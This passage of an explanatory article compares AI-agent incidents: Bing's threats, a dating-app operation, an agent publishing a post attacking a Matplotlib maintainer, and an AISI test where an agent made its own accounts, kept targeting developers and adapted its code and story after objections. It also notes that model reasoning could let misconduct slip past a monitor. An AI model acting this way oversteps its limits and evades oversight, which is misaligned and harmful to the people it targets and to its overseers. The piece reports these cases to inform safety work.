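Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead an agent's supervisors. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the GitHub attack immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic in which a monitor would probably have missed the misconduct, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In October 2026, AISI was sharing the records with METR, an independent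 organisation that evaluates AI models, for review.

By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had all disclosed unintended behavior by their agents. Not all of these disclosures involved pressure on people. In July's intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems.

### From writing to acting

The table sets the two cases beside Bing's threats in 2023 and the dating apps that used Claude to talk to their members.

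| | Bing's threats | Dating apps | Matplotlib | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Microsoft: answer questions | The studio: earn money from conversations | The operator: fix scientific software | AISI: find data in a simulated network |
| Who chose the harmful means | Apparently no person | The studio | Probably the agent | The agent |
| Access | Messages to its own user | Profiles and messages on more than 20 apps | A GitHub account and a blog | The open internet, where it created its own accounts |
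| People targeted | Users already chatting with it | At least 25,000 in two weeks | One | Two developers |
| What stopped it | It had no way to carry out its threats | Anthropic disrupted the operation | The maintainers kept the request closed, and the operator later shut the agent down | A student's warning, the maintainer's refusal and AISI's shutdown |
| Known harm | Distress to some users | Deceived users, with unknown losses | Damage to one man's reputation and privacy | None found |

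Bing's chatbot wrote the most menacing text of the four, but it could show that text only to the person it was threatening. MJ Rathbun's post was milder but did more damage, because the agent could publish a post about a named person and its operator had told it not to ask for approval. A rule requiring the operator to read any such post first would have given someone a chance to stop it.

In AISI's test, limiting the agent's initial accounts would not have been enough, because it could open new ones. It also kept going after people objected, changing the code and its story in response. Tests that score only the text of a single manipulative message can't show whether a model would persist and adapt like this. AISI has since been adding finer controls on internet access, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a run.

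Neither agent got its code accepted or approached more than a handful of people. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could attack thousands of people. That is plausible, but the person would be choosing to cause the harm.
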